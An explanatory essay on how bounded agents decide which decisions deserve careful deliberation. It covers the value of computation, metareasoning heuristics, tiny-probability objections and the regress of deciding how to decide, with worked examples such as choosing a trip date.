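# Deciding which decisions deserve careful thought: how a bounded agent recognises, flags and deliberates on high-stakes choices

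## Why an agent should not think equally hard about every decision

A bounded agent is a person or machine with limited time, memory and computing power. Thinking uses these resources, so the agent cannot think hard about every decision. It needs a way to notice the few decisions on which much else depends and treat them differently from the rest. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem since the 1950s, many of them under the heading of bounded rationality.

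Someone planning a trip to see colleagues abroad has to pick a date and a plane seat. Once she has picked the date, she books flights and a hotel, arranges childcare and asks four people to keep an afternoon free. If the date turns out to be wrong, she has to redo all of that, whereas no other arrangement depends on the seat. If she spends ten minutes on each choice, she wastes most of the time she spends on the seat, and she may not think about the date for long enough to notice that it falls in her daughter's exam week.

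Deliberation is weighing options against one another before choosing, rather than acting on a default or a habit. When the traveller chooses the second week of May, she forms an intention, which is a commitment to a future action that she treats as settled and plans around. The flights, hotel, childcare and meetings are dependent intentions, because she would have to drop or redo them if she changed the date. The stakes of a decision are how much better or worse things go depending on which option she chooses. Decisions with more dependent intentions usually have higher stakes, but not always. If every week in May would suit everyone equally well, the choice of week has low stakes however much she later builds on it, and she may as well pick one at random.

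Her default choice is what she would choose if she thought no further, such as the first week that looks free in her calendar. Deliberation cost is whatever thinking uses up, including time, computation and the opportunities that pass meanwhile. She makes most choices with a quick procedure, such as taking the aisle seat if there is one. For a few, she has a careful procedure, which here means looking at several weeks, asking the colleagues and checking the school calendar. A flag is the stored mark that sends a decision to the careful procedure. Storing the mark helps because she may notice on Monday that the date matters but have no free hour before Thursday.

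Suppose the trip involves forty choices. Spending ten minutes on each would take 400 minutes. If she instead spends half a minute on each of thirty-eight and an hour on each of the other two, the total is 139 minutes, about a third of the time, and the two big choices get six times as much thought. This only helps if she picks the right two and can do so quickly.

An agent can also reasonably leave small choices open. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, observed that he might plan to do something this afternoon but would rarely plan to do it at 3:07:13 PM. Most small differences in scheduling barely change a plan's value, and a plan with fewer fixed details is less likely to conflict with later plans. Pollock would also adopt a plan to fly to Los Angeles before knowing the flight schedule, then fill in the details once he had it.

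### Why thinking costs something even when computation is cheap

Cheaper computation reduces the problem somewhat. If the traveller can give the seat map to a program that compares every row in a millisecond, she should, because a thorough comparison then takes almost no time or effort. But deliberation also uses resources other than processor time.

Another reason to limit deliberation is that the world can change while an agent is thinking. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack made this central to their account of limited agents. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) argues that the longer an agent deliberates, the greater the chance that some change will undermine her assumptions. They criticised planning programs of the time for typically assuming that nothing would change until the plan was ready. The traveller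 who spends a fortnight comparing fares for five possible weeks may find that those fares are no longer available.

Deliberating also delays other matters. Until the traveller settles the date, she cannot book the childcare or confirm the meetings, so the decision that most deserves thought is also the one whose delay holds up the most. Her attention is limited too, and whatever she gives to choosing a seat is unavailable for something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, later work that puts the figure nearer four, and Nilli Lavie's proposal that hard tasks draw on a finite pool of cognitive resources.

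Some problems need more computation than any agent could realistically do. The same encyclopedia article gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which a person wants to make sure that her beliefs do not contradict one another. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2^140, or about 1.4 × 10^42, ways of marking them true or false, and checking them all would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The article describes these combinations as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form fewer than ten thousand pairs.) Each added belief doubles the work, so a machine twice as fast could handle only one more belief in the same time.

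### Where the idea comes from

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is the founding work on this subject. Economists of his day assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and computes the best choice. Simon wrote that he knew of no evidence that people perform such computations when a situation is at all complex. He proposed a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

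Simon's best-known suggestion is that an agent sets an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as satisfactory, and takes the first option that meets it. For example, a man selling a house sets an acceptance price and sells to the first bidder who exceeds it. The standard rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon also worked out the acceptance price that would be best on average, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. But to calculate it, the seller needs to know almost everything about future offers. Simon thought that real sellers start high and adjust the price as they see what offers come in.

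A less famous passage in the same paper is more relevant to the traveller's problem. An early choice often affects what later choices can yield, but planning the whole sequence at once takes too much computation. Simon therefore suggested valuing each choice by its immediate pay-off and the "position" in which it leaves the agent for later. The traveller's choice of seat has only an immediate pay-off, while her choice of date matters almost entirely because of the position it leaves her in.

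Simon doubted that an agent could weigh the cost of searching against its benefits, since it "does not in general know these costs". The British statistician I. J. Good was more willing to include the cost of thinking in the calculation. In 1952 he pointed out that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and concluded that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, 2011). By 1971 he had named the resulting ideal Type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz brought the idea into artificial intelligence. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under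 Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he considered programs whose answers improve the longer they run, and asked how to balance the benefit of further computation against the cost of acting on a partial result.

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, explained how one decision can save an agent from having to make others, which neither Simon nor Good had done. He treated intentions as elements of partial plans that the agent uses in later reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, who turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, illustrate it with a woman who has decided to attend a meeting. She need not keep asking whether to go. She can work out how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it and assume in her other plans that she will be present. A plan can also stay partial, so someone who intends to buy a book on the way back can leave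 open which credit card to use.

Settling the date saves the traveller a great deal of thought because her later reasoning can take it for granted. It also concentrates risk, since a careless choice of date affects every booking she makes afterwards. An agent with no intentions would have no decisions of this kind, but it would constantly have to start its reasoning again.

### Importance, difficulty and urgency

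People who say that a decision "needs thought" may mean that it is important, difficult or urgent. A decision is important when its stakes are high, difficult when it takes a lot of thinking to tell which option is better, and urgent when the chance to choose will soon pass. A decision can be any one of these without being the others.

Renewing a passport eight months before a trip is important because the trip depends on it. It isn't difficult or urgent, since there is one sensible option and plenty of time.

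A decision can be difficult without being important or urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* includes a classic example from 1967 by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strictly applied, the theory of rational choice requires her to compute the digit, because it follows from things she already knows. Savage objected that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. If the prize is one euro and there is no deadline, the question is still difficult, but it matters little whether she gets it right.

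A decision can be urgent without deserving careful thought. A plane passenger may have five seconds to choose tea or coffee before the attendant moves on, but she will be content with either.

High stakes alone don't make a decision worth careful thought. The encyclopedia article on resource-bounded agents gives the example of a person who sees an unsupervised child fall off a pier into a lake. The stakes are very high, but there is little time and nothing to work out, so a bystander who stops to weigh options does worse than one who acts at once. Thinking helps when it might improve the choice, which it can't do if the default is already right. This is the core of what decision theorists call the value of computation.

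Difficulty is probably the most misleading guide of the three. Two options are often hard to compare because they are nearly equally good, so it matters little which one the agent takes. The traveller can spend an evening choosing between two similar hotels at similar prices, and the effort will feel like evidence that the decision deserved it. Choosing the date, meanwhile, may have felt easy because the first free week came to mind and no alternative did. Urgency misleads by drawing attention to whatever has a deadline. The date has no deadline at first, but it needs an hour's thought before the bookings start to accumulate.

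### The task, and how to judge whether an agent does it well

For a bounded agent, then, the work divides into five steps:

1. Price the thinking: estimate what more thought about a decision could gain and what it would use up.
2. Find the dependencies: see which other intentions would have to go if this decision changed.
3. Set the flag: apply a cheap test, the trigger, to decisions as they come up, and mark the few that pass.
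4. Deliberate on the flagged decisions, and stop when further thought no longer pays.
5. Keep the result or reopen it. Reopening deliberation on a matter that an intention had settled is called reconsideration, and an agent that does it constantly loses what the intention was meant to save.

These steps constrain one another. If an agent fully worked out the stakes and dependencies of every choice, sorting the choices would take as much effort as it hoped to avoid in deliberation. The trigger for careful thought therefore has to rely on rough signs.

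An agent should be judged by the value of its decisions across its entire run, minus what it loses by thinking about them. In symbols, it does well to the extent that E[V − Σ(tᵢ + dᵢ)] is high, where V is the value of everything that follows from its choices taken together, tᵢ is what the agent loses by applying the trigger to the i-th decision, dᵢ is what it loses by deliberating on that decision (zero or close to it for most), and E is the expected value. V covers the whole run because a well-chosen date is valuable largely for the flights and meetings that go well as a result, and adding up separate scores for each decision would count those benefits twice. Losses from delay should also be counted only once. If the fare rises while the traveller thinks, the increase can be included in either V or dᵢ, but not both.

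Russell and Subramanian use a chess program to explain why an agent should be judged over its entire run, although Good's definition seems to concern one decision at a time. For a single move under a time limit, the ideal is whichever sequence of computations finds the best move before the clock runs out. Identifying that sequence can take a great deal of computation, and any shortcut quick enough to use will sometimes pick a worse one. Judged on a single move, the shortcut is a mistake each time this happens. It makes sense only as part of a program that has to handle every position it may meet, so they propose to judge the program. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on that hardware in that environment.

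Simon's doubt still applies, since the agent rarely knows the quantities in the formula. But a standard for judging a procedure need not be an instruction that the agent follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but nobody would teach children to add by reciting them. Pollock went further in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, arguing that a realistic agent cannot even aim to find optimal plans.

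An agent can fail this standard as easily by thinking too little about the date as by thinking too much about the seat. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that spend too much effort on trivial tasks, includes the same caution that economising differs from always doing less. A single bad result is also weak evidence of a bad procedure. A traveller who never studies the seat map will sometimes spend a nine-hour flight in a middle seat beside the lavatory, but her procedure is at fault only if this happens often enough to outweigh the time she saved on all her other flights.

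## What a piece of thinking is worth

The traveller has a default week for her trip and is wondering whether to spend an hour comparing it with another. The hour is worthwhile if the week she chooses afterwards will, on average, beat the default by more than the hour costs her. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this comparison into a formula in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), which Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises. Let α be the default action, S a computation and α′ the action that the agent would choose after S. If U is the value of an action and C(S) is the cost of the time that S takes, the value of S is

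V(S) = U(α′) − U(α) − C(S)

The agent cannot know U(α′) before it has done the thinking, so it has to work with expected values:

value of computation = expected value of the choice after thinking − expected value of the default choice − deliberation cost

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the same quantity for computer programs. Their rule is to keep computing while some further amount of computation has positive expected value, and then to act.

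An hour's thought can help the traveller because she can act on what she finds. She switches if the other week now looks better, and otherwise keeps the default and has lost only the hour. She has no reason to expect beforehand that thinking will make the other week look better, because if she did, she should already think more highly of it.

### Thinking that cannot change the choice

If the agent would make the same choice whatever the thinking turned up, the first two terms of the formula are equal and only the cost remains. The thinking has no benefit, even if it teaches the agent a lot about its options. (It may still help with a later decision, in which case the benefit belongs in that decision's account.)

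Horvitz and colleagues' main example shows how a program can detect that it has reached this point. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and they do nothing, she may have a cardiac arrest. Weighing these outcomes gives the probability of respiratory failure above which the doctors should use the ventilator.

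The program calculates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. An exact answer takes a long time, but the program can quickly find a lower and an upper limit and then narrow the gap between them. On a 1980s computer, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds.

Suppose the threshold for recommending the ventilator is 30%. While the limits on the probability are 10% and 80%, more computation might change the recommendation. Once the limits narrow to 40% and 75%, the program should stop, since every value in that range is above the threshold. It should often stop sooner, because treatment does less good the longer a patient in respiratory failure waits for it. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the calculation could cross the decision threshold well before it reached its final answer.

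### A worked example

Let D be how much better the traveller's other week is than her default week, in whatever units she uses to compare trips. She thinks the other week is probably worse but isn't sure. Suppose her belief about D is a normal distribution with mean −10 and standard deviation 20. She then gives the other week a 31% chance of being better.

Perfect deliberation would tell her D exactly. If D were positive she would switch and gain D, and if it were negative she would keep the default and gain nothing. Before she starts, perfect deliberation is therefore worth E[max(D, 0)], the average of D with every negative value replaced by zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

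E[max(D, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Here this comes to −10 × 0.309 + 20 × 0.352, or about 4 units. She should be willing to pay 3 units for perfect deliberation but not 5. And if perfect deliberation isn't worth 5 units, no imperfect deliberation can be worth 5 either.

Multiplying the mean and the standard deviation by ten also multiplies the value of thinking by ten. But if the mean falls to −100 while the standard deviation stays at 20, the value of thinking falls almost to zero.

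| Mean and standard deviation of D | Average difference between the options | Chance that the other week is better | Average gain if it is | Value of perfect deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and 20 | 18 | 31% | 13 | 4 |
| −100 and 200 | 179 | 31% | 128 | 40 |
| −100 and 20 | 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 4 | 0.000001 |

High stakes make thinking valuable only when it has a real chance of changing her mind. The stakes are high in the last row, where choosing the wrong week would typically lose her 100 units, perhaps because all her colleagues are away then. But she is almost certain which week is right, so even a few seconds' thought would lose her more than it could gain.

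The same formula shows why choosing between the two similar hotels isn't worth an evening of thought. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, she has an even chance of changing her mind, but perfect deliberation is worth only 0.4 units.

Real deliberation seldom settles D completely, so its value depends on how far it is likely to move her estimate. Suppose that, before she starts an hour's thought, the estimate she will end up with has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then gives 0.83 units. Halving the likely movement has cut the value of thinking by almost four-fifths, because a smaller movement will seldom change her choice.

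### Thinking as a series of actions

The traveller's hour consists of smaller steps, such as checking the school calendar, looking up a fare and emailing a colleague. What she learns from each step affects which one she should take next, or whether she should stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent picks an action, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a robot crossing a room, the states might be positions and the actions movements.

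In a metalevel Markov decision process, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. It has four parts:

- The state is the set of results from all the computations so far. These results determine the agent's current estimate of each option.
- The available actions are to run another computation or to stop.
- After a computation, the agent moves to a new state according to the probability of each possible result, given the earlier results.
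- Each computation costs c. When the agent stops, its reward is the estimated value of the option that now looks best.

The agent does well to the extent that E[(estimated value of the best-looking option when it stops) − cN] is high, where N is the number of computations it performs. A policy is a rule that specifies, for every state the agent might be in, which computation to perform next or whether to stop. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) points out that such a policy can also describe a strategy a person could use. The traveller's strategy might be to check the school calendar first, give up on the other week if it clashes with an exam, and otherwise email the colleagues.

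Hay and colleagues used this model to prove a limit on how much thinking the best policy does. The agent could always stop immediately, so the best policy must do at least as well as that. Its average spending on computation therefore can't exceed the average improvement in its choice, which in turn can't exceed the value of perfect information. Dividing by the cost of one computation gives

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

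In the first version of the example, if the traveller loses half a unit with each step, the best policy takes at most eight steps on average.

A particular run can be much longer than the average. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. It simulates the second option repeatedly to find out which. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which cancel out. (The paper gives this chance as 1 in 3.) Long sequences of cancellations are rare, but no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough.

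### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The best policy usually takes too much computation to find, so Russell and Wefald suggested a shortcut. The agent values each computation as if it would be the last, and stops when no single computation is worth the time it takes. It can therefore stop too early when two computations could change its choice but one could not.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run simulations, each predicting whether one city will suffer severe damage. In their model, the penalty is 1 unit for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers severe damage. Before any simulation, the manager gives each city a 10% chance of severe damage. Their rule for updating that chance gives the following figures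 for a city whose simulations show no severe damage.

| Simulations so far | Chance of severe damage | Expected loss without evacuation | Expected loss with evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| One, no severe damage | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Two, no severe damage | 3.3% | 0.67 | 1 |

Her default is to evacuate. If a first simulation predicts severe damage, she still evacuates, and if it doesn't, the two options become equally good. She gains nothing either way, so if each simulation uses up 0.05 units and she looks only one step ahead, she won't run any. But two reassuring simulations would let her skip the evacuation and save a third of a unit. The chance of getting both is 85.5%, so a plan to run a second simulation if the first is reassuring would gain 0.285 units on average. It would use up an average of 0.095 units, because she wouldn't always need the second simulation.

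The traveller can make the same mistake. Suppose the uncertainty about D in the first version of her example comes from four independent unknowns, such as fares and childcare, each with a standard deviation of 10. Settling one of them is worth 0.83 units, as calculated above. If settling each one takes effort equivalent to 0.9 units, she won't settle any while she looks only one step ahead, even though settling all four would take 3.6 units of effort and be worth almost 4.

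Hay and colleagues proved that an agent using the shortcut may stop computing too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. They also found that stopping is safe if the agent, using the shortcut, would stop both in its current state and in every state it could reach from there. The tornado example doesn't meet this condition, because after one reassuring simulation, a second is worth 0.32 units before its cost, even to a manager who looks only one step ahead.

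One-step lookahead also gives the best policy when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) doubt that this is common, since planning programs rarely improve smoothly. Their example is a route planner whose solution changes sharply when it finds a different way round an obstacle.

The shortcut can still be useful. Russell and Wefald acknowledged in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that its assumption does not hold in general. But their program for the board game Othello, which used the shortcut, soundly beat a program using the standard alpha-beta method while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

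### Estimating the full value

Callaway and colleagues found a way to look further ahead without calculating the best policy. They started from the fact that the full benefit of a computation, before costs, is normally at least the benefit if the agent had to choose straight afterwards, and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the full benefit itself. For the first simulation of a city in the tornado example, the lower bound is zero, although the full value is not.

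Their method takes a weighted average of the two bounds and a third quantity, the value of perfect information about only the unknowns the computation concerns. It then subtracts a weighted penalty, which allows for further computations that may follow. To find the weights, the program tries different combinations on many practice problems and keeps the one that does best.

They tested the method on three kinds of artificial problem:

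- In the first, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur and decide when to stop gathering evidence. Its score was at most 5.19% below that of the best possible policy, and on average 20.3% above that of one-step lookahead in the cases where more than one observation was worthwhile.
- In the second, it had to choose among two to five options after simulating them. It achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, with an average of 0.654 against 0.60 for one-step lookahead. A program that always thought for as long as it was allowed scored only 0.20, because the cost of thinking used up most of what it won.
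- In the third, it had to plan a path through a branching tree of rewards. On small trees it achieved 98.4% of the best possible score. Finding the best policy for larger trees would have taken more than six hours, so the authors could only compare the method with other shortcuts, which it beat.

The first test also showed when looking ahead matters. When the penalty for each computation was 0.1 units, the program needed only the one-step value. When the penalty was 0.001, the value of perfect information was the more useful of the two bounds. This makes sense, because an agent that can run many computations can lose more by judging each one as if it were the last.

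These results are for small problems whose structure the program knew exactly. Budd and colleagues object that a practical planning program can't know so exactly how its own computations will turn out, and that the method scales poorly to more complex problems. They instead train a program on records of how a planner's solutions improve over time. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. In the tornado test it took a few milliseconds, which is negligible beside simulations lasting 15 minutes to 16 hours but could easily be too much for a decision like choosing a seat.

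Go is a test closer to the traveller's problem, because a player must divide thinking time among many decisions. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to stop simulating when another simulation seemed worth less than a fixed amount, and to save the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the same program using a standard method. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were plenty.

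### The objection from tiny probabilities

If the value of thinking grows with the stakes, a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to call for an enormous amount of thought. Suppose the traveller's choice of seat has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a loss of a trillion units. If thinking could reveal the danger, she could justify up to 1,000 units' worth of thought about the seat. She can always imagine a larger loss, so she might never have reason to stop thinking.

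This is a version of a philosophical puzzle called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to come back with a great deal of money. However little the victim trusts him, the stranger can name a sum so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

The puzzle carries over to deliberation less directly than it seems to. Say the danger has probability p and would cost L, and the traveller can remove it by taking a precaution that costs k. Without further thought she can take the precaution or run the risk, whichever has the lower expected cost. If she knew for certain whether the danger was real, she would pay k only when it was, which would cost her pk on average. The value of finding out is therefore

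min(pL, k) − pk

This is always less than k, however large L is. When a small precaution would prevent an enormous possible loss, the size of the loss is a reason to take the precaution, and thinking can help only by showing that it isn't necessary.

The objection is much stronger when no option is safe. If either seat might lead to the trillion-unit loss, and only thinking can tell her which, then perfect deliberation is worth about pL, which has no upper limit. A common answer to the mugger is that keeping the wallet might lead to an equally huge reward by an equally unlikely route, so the remote possibilities cancel out. That may be a reason not to pay, but it makes this problem worse, because it doesn't reduce the value of knowing which possibility is real.

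### Replies to the objection

One reply is that thinking would almost certainly fail to find the danger. Let q be the chance that the traveller would detect a real danger and avoid it. The thinking is then worth pqL rather than pL, before subtracting the value of the time it takes. An hour spent studying a seat map has almost no chance of uncovering an obscure chain of events. If q is also one in a billion, the hour is worth a millionth of a unit. This reply is probably enough in everyday cases.

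It works in general only if pq shrinks at least as fast as L grows. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* describes a way of assigning probabilities that would help ensure this by setting the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people at roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. A mugger who adds a zero to the number of people then makes his claim ten times less likely, so its expected value stays the same.

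Other ways of assigning probabilities don't have this property. The LessWrong wiki's entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, considers a rule that gives higher probabilities to outcomes with shorter descriptions. A few symbols can describe an enormous number of lives, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability falls. If L grows a hundredfold each time pq falls tenfold, the value of thinking grows tenfold each time, and this reply fails.

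*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* argues that once the claimed stakes are large enough, a claim is so improbable at the outset that no evidence a person is likely to obtain would make it worth acting on. Investigating it would then be pointless, because what they found would be unlikely to change the choice. But for an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes, this requires the probability to fall faster than the stakes rise. If it falls only in proportion, evidence that makes the claim a thousand times more likely also makes its expected value a thousand times larger, however large the stakes.

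Another reply is to cap the thinking. Hay and colleagues note that a deadline or a budget can be added to their model. A cap works however fast the stakes grow, because the agent stops when it reaches the limit. If the cap comes from a real deadline, such as the closing of the aircraft doors, it is one of the facts of the problem. If the agent has chosen the cap, it may stop while further thought is still worthwhile by the formula. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post about enormous values, would allow this, because it treats decision theory as a tool that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. With only a cap on total thinking time, far-fetched disasters could still take all of it and leave none for the date of the trip, so the agent would need a cap on each decision as well.

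The agent could also have bounded utilities, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad it considers any outcome. The stakes then can't keep growing, and the limit on average thinking that Hay and colleagues proved always applies. They assumed bounded utilities for simplicity. Without a bound, the value of perfect information can be infinite, in which case their result places no limit on average thinking. This would happen if the loss had a 1 in 2 chance of being 4 units, a 1 in 4 chance of being 16, a 1 in 8 chance of being 64, and so on, and perfect information would always let the agent avoid it.

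This reply holds no matter how much faster the imagined stakes grow than their probabilities shrink, but a bound can still be high enough to justify a great deal of thinking. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which is about options with infinite expected value, objects that bounding utilities requires us to change our values even in finite cases. Someone who thinks that saving twice as many lives is twice as good would have to abandon that view for large enough numbers.

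Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. A theory may be reckless, recommending that an agent give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vastly better. It may be timid, permitting an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that follows the value of computation is reckless about its own time if its utilities are unbounded, and timid if they are bounded.

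*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes a less demanding standard than maximising expected value. It requires an agent to choose one option over another when the first is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney shows that this standard agrees with expected value in many ordinary cases if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of its choice. But the standard doesn't require the agent to accept an option whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme pay-off. Thinking longer about the seat is such an option, so by this standard the traveller may take the aisle and move on to choosing the date.

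## How to choose an amount of thinking without an endless regress

Before the traveller spends an hour comparing weeks, she can estimate whether the comparison is worth an hour. The estimate also takes time, perhaps five minutes. If she must first check whether the estimate is worth five minutes, then she must also check whether that check is worthwhile, and so on, and she never starts comparing weeks.

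The argument has four premises:

1. A rational agent deliberates only after weighing whether the deliberation is worth its cost.
2. This weighing is itself deliberation and has a cost.
3. Premise 1 applies at every level, so the agent must also weigh the weighing, and so on.
4. A bounded agent cannot complete an endless series of weighings.

Together these imply that a bounded agent can never rationally deliberate about anything. Holly Smith asked in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) whether there really is a regress problem. People obviously do stop deliberating, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

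One reason to reject premise 4 is that the time needed may shrink at each level, but this works only if each level takes much less time than the one below. If each weighing takes a tenth as long as the thinking it concerns, an hour's thought needs six minutes of weighing, which itself needs 36 seconds of weighing, and so on, so the whole endless series adds less than seven minutes. However, Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem.

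### How hard exact weighing can be

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved results about this difficulty for three tasks in metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

One task is to divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems. In one example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by running its planning program for longer on each. The best five-hour plan gives three hours to the first city and two to the second, which saves 2.5 units. If the company had six hours, the best plan would give them all to the third city and save 4 units, so it can't find the six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour one.

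Another task is to decide which options to examine before choosing one. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, worth 5, 3 and 2 units, or not dig, which saves effort worth 1 unit. The chance of gold is 1 in 8, and the chances of silver and copper are 1 in 2 each. The robot has five units of time for tests, and the silver test takes three while the others take two each. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. Otherwise it should test for copper.

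The last task is to identify the situation the agent is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and the wrong manoeuvre would destroy the robot. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. This raises its expected score from 1/3 to 5/12, although a robot that looked only one step ahead would see no value in dropping the object.

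| What the agent must work out | How hard it is | Restrictions that don't make it easy |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide time among problems | NP-complete | The agent can predict exactly how much more thinking would help |
| Which option to examine first | NP-hard | It can examine each option at most once, and the final values are all −1, 0 or 1 |
| Which questions to ask to identify its situation | PSPACE-hard | With only one possible answer to each question in each situation, it is still NP-hard |

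A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. "Quickly" here means that the time needed doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. PSPACE-hard problems, which include planning a long series of moves when a random event follows each move, are probably harder still.

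These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that are usually fast or nearly optimal. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. The results also don't cover agents that have no fixed budget for thinking but lose some value with each step. Dividing time among problems becomes easy if each extra unit of time spent on a problem improves its solution less than the one before, but many programs run for a while before they improve anything.

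The traveller's version of that task is small enough to solve anyway. A computer could divide two hours among forty choices, in one-minute units, by filling in a table with about 300,000 additions, which takes well under a second. But she would first have to know how much each extra minute would improve each choice, and she has no quick way to find out. So we can't safely assume that each level will take less effort than the last, even where the arithmetic is easy.

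### Completing the list of options

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, rejects premise 1. He imagines an agent choosing between $100 and a prize that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so he has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know which option is better.

He therefore has more than two options. He could try to find out whether the number is prime, but he may not know how long that would take. He could buy a book of algorithms to help him choose a method, but he may be unsure about the book too. Each new option brings new uncertainty and new ways to reduce it.

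Let O be a set of options, U(O) the agent's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the set of options once it includes every way of reducing that uncertainty. The list is complete when

O = D(U(O))

Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point. Lipman proved that one always exists, but an economist may not reach it by adding a first level of options, then a second, and so on through all the finite levels. She may have to combine all those levels into one set and continue from there, in a transfinite sequence.

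The economist uses this sequence to build a complete model of the agent, but the agent doesn't go through it himself. In the finished model, he takes whichever option looks best to him, whether that is the $100 or the book. He may evaluate his own deliberation if that looks best, but he doesn't have to do so before choosing.

Lipman's theorem supports his claim that economists can consistently model a bounded agent as choosing the best decision procedure, but it gives the traveller little guidance. He allows an agent's perception of its options to be completely wrong, so if a glance at the seat map convinces her that choosing a seat deserves a whole evening, spending the evening on it is correct by his standard. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that a problem with so many levels looks less and less like one that a bounded agent faces.

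Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser published another analysis of the regress in 1988. Lipman discovered it after finishing his paper and described its approach and conclusions as quite different from his. Thorstad also cites a discouraging result that Mongin published in 2000 on whether the hierarchy has a solution that properly connects the rationality of a procedure with the rationality of its results. Mongin found such a solution only if the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the world is like. The traveller, for example, would have to pick the same week whatever her daughter's school calendar showed. This doesn't contradict Lipman, because a complete list of options need not contain one that meets Mongin's conditions.

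### When good thinking leads to a bad choice

Thorstad treats the regress together with another puzzle. Suppose someone needs a hotel room for a conference and decides to book the first one she finds that costs under $150, has at least three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles. This procedure saves time and seems rational, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149, a choice that seems irrational. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that in such cases "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", which sounds like a contradiction.

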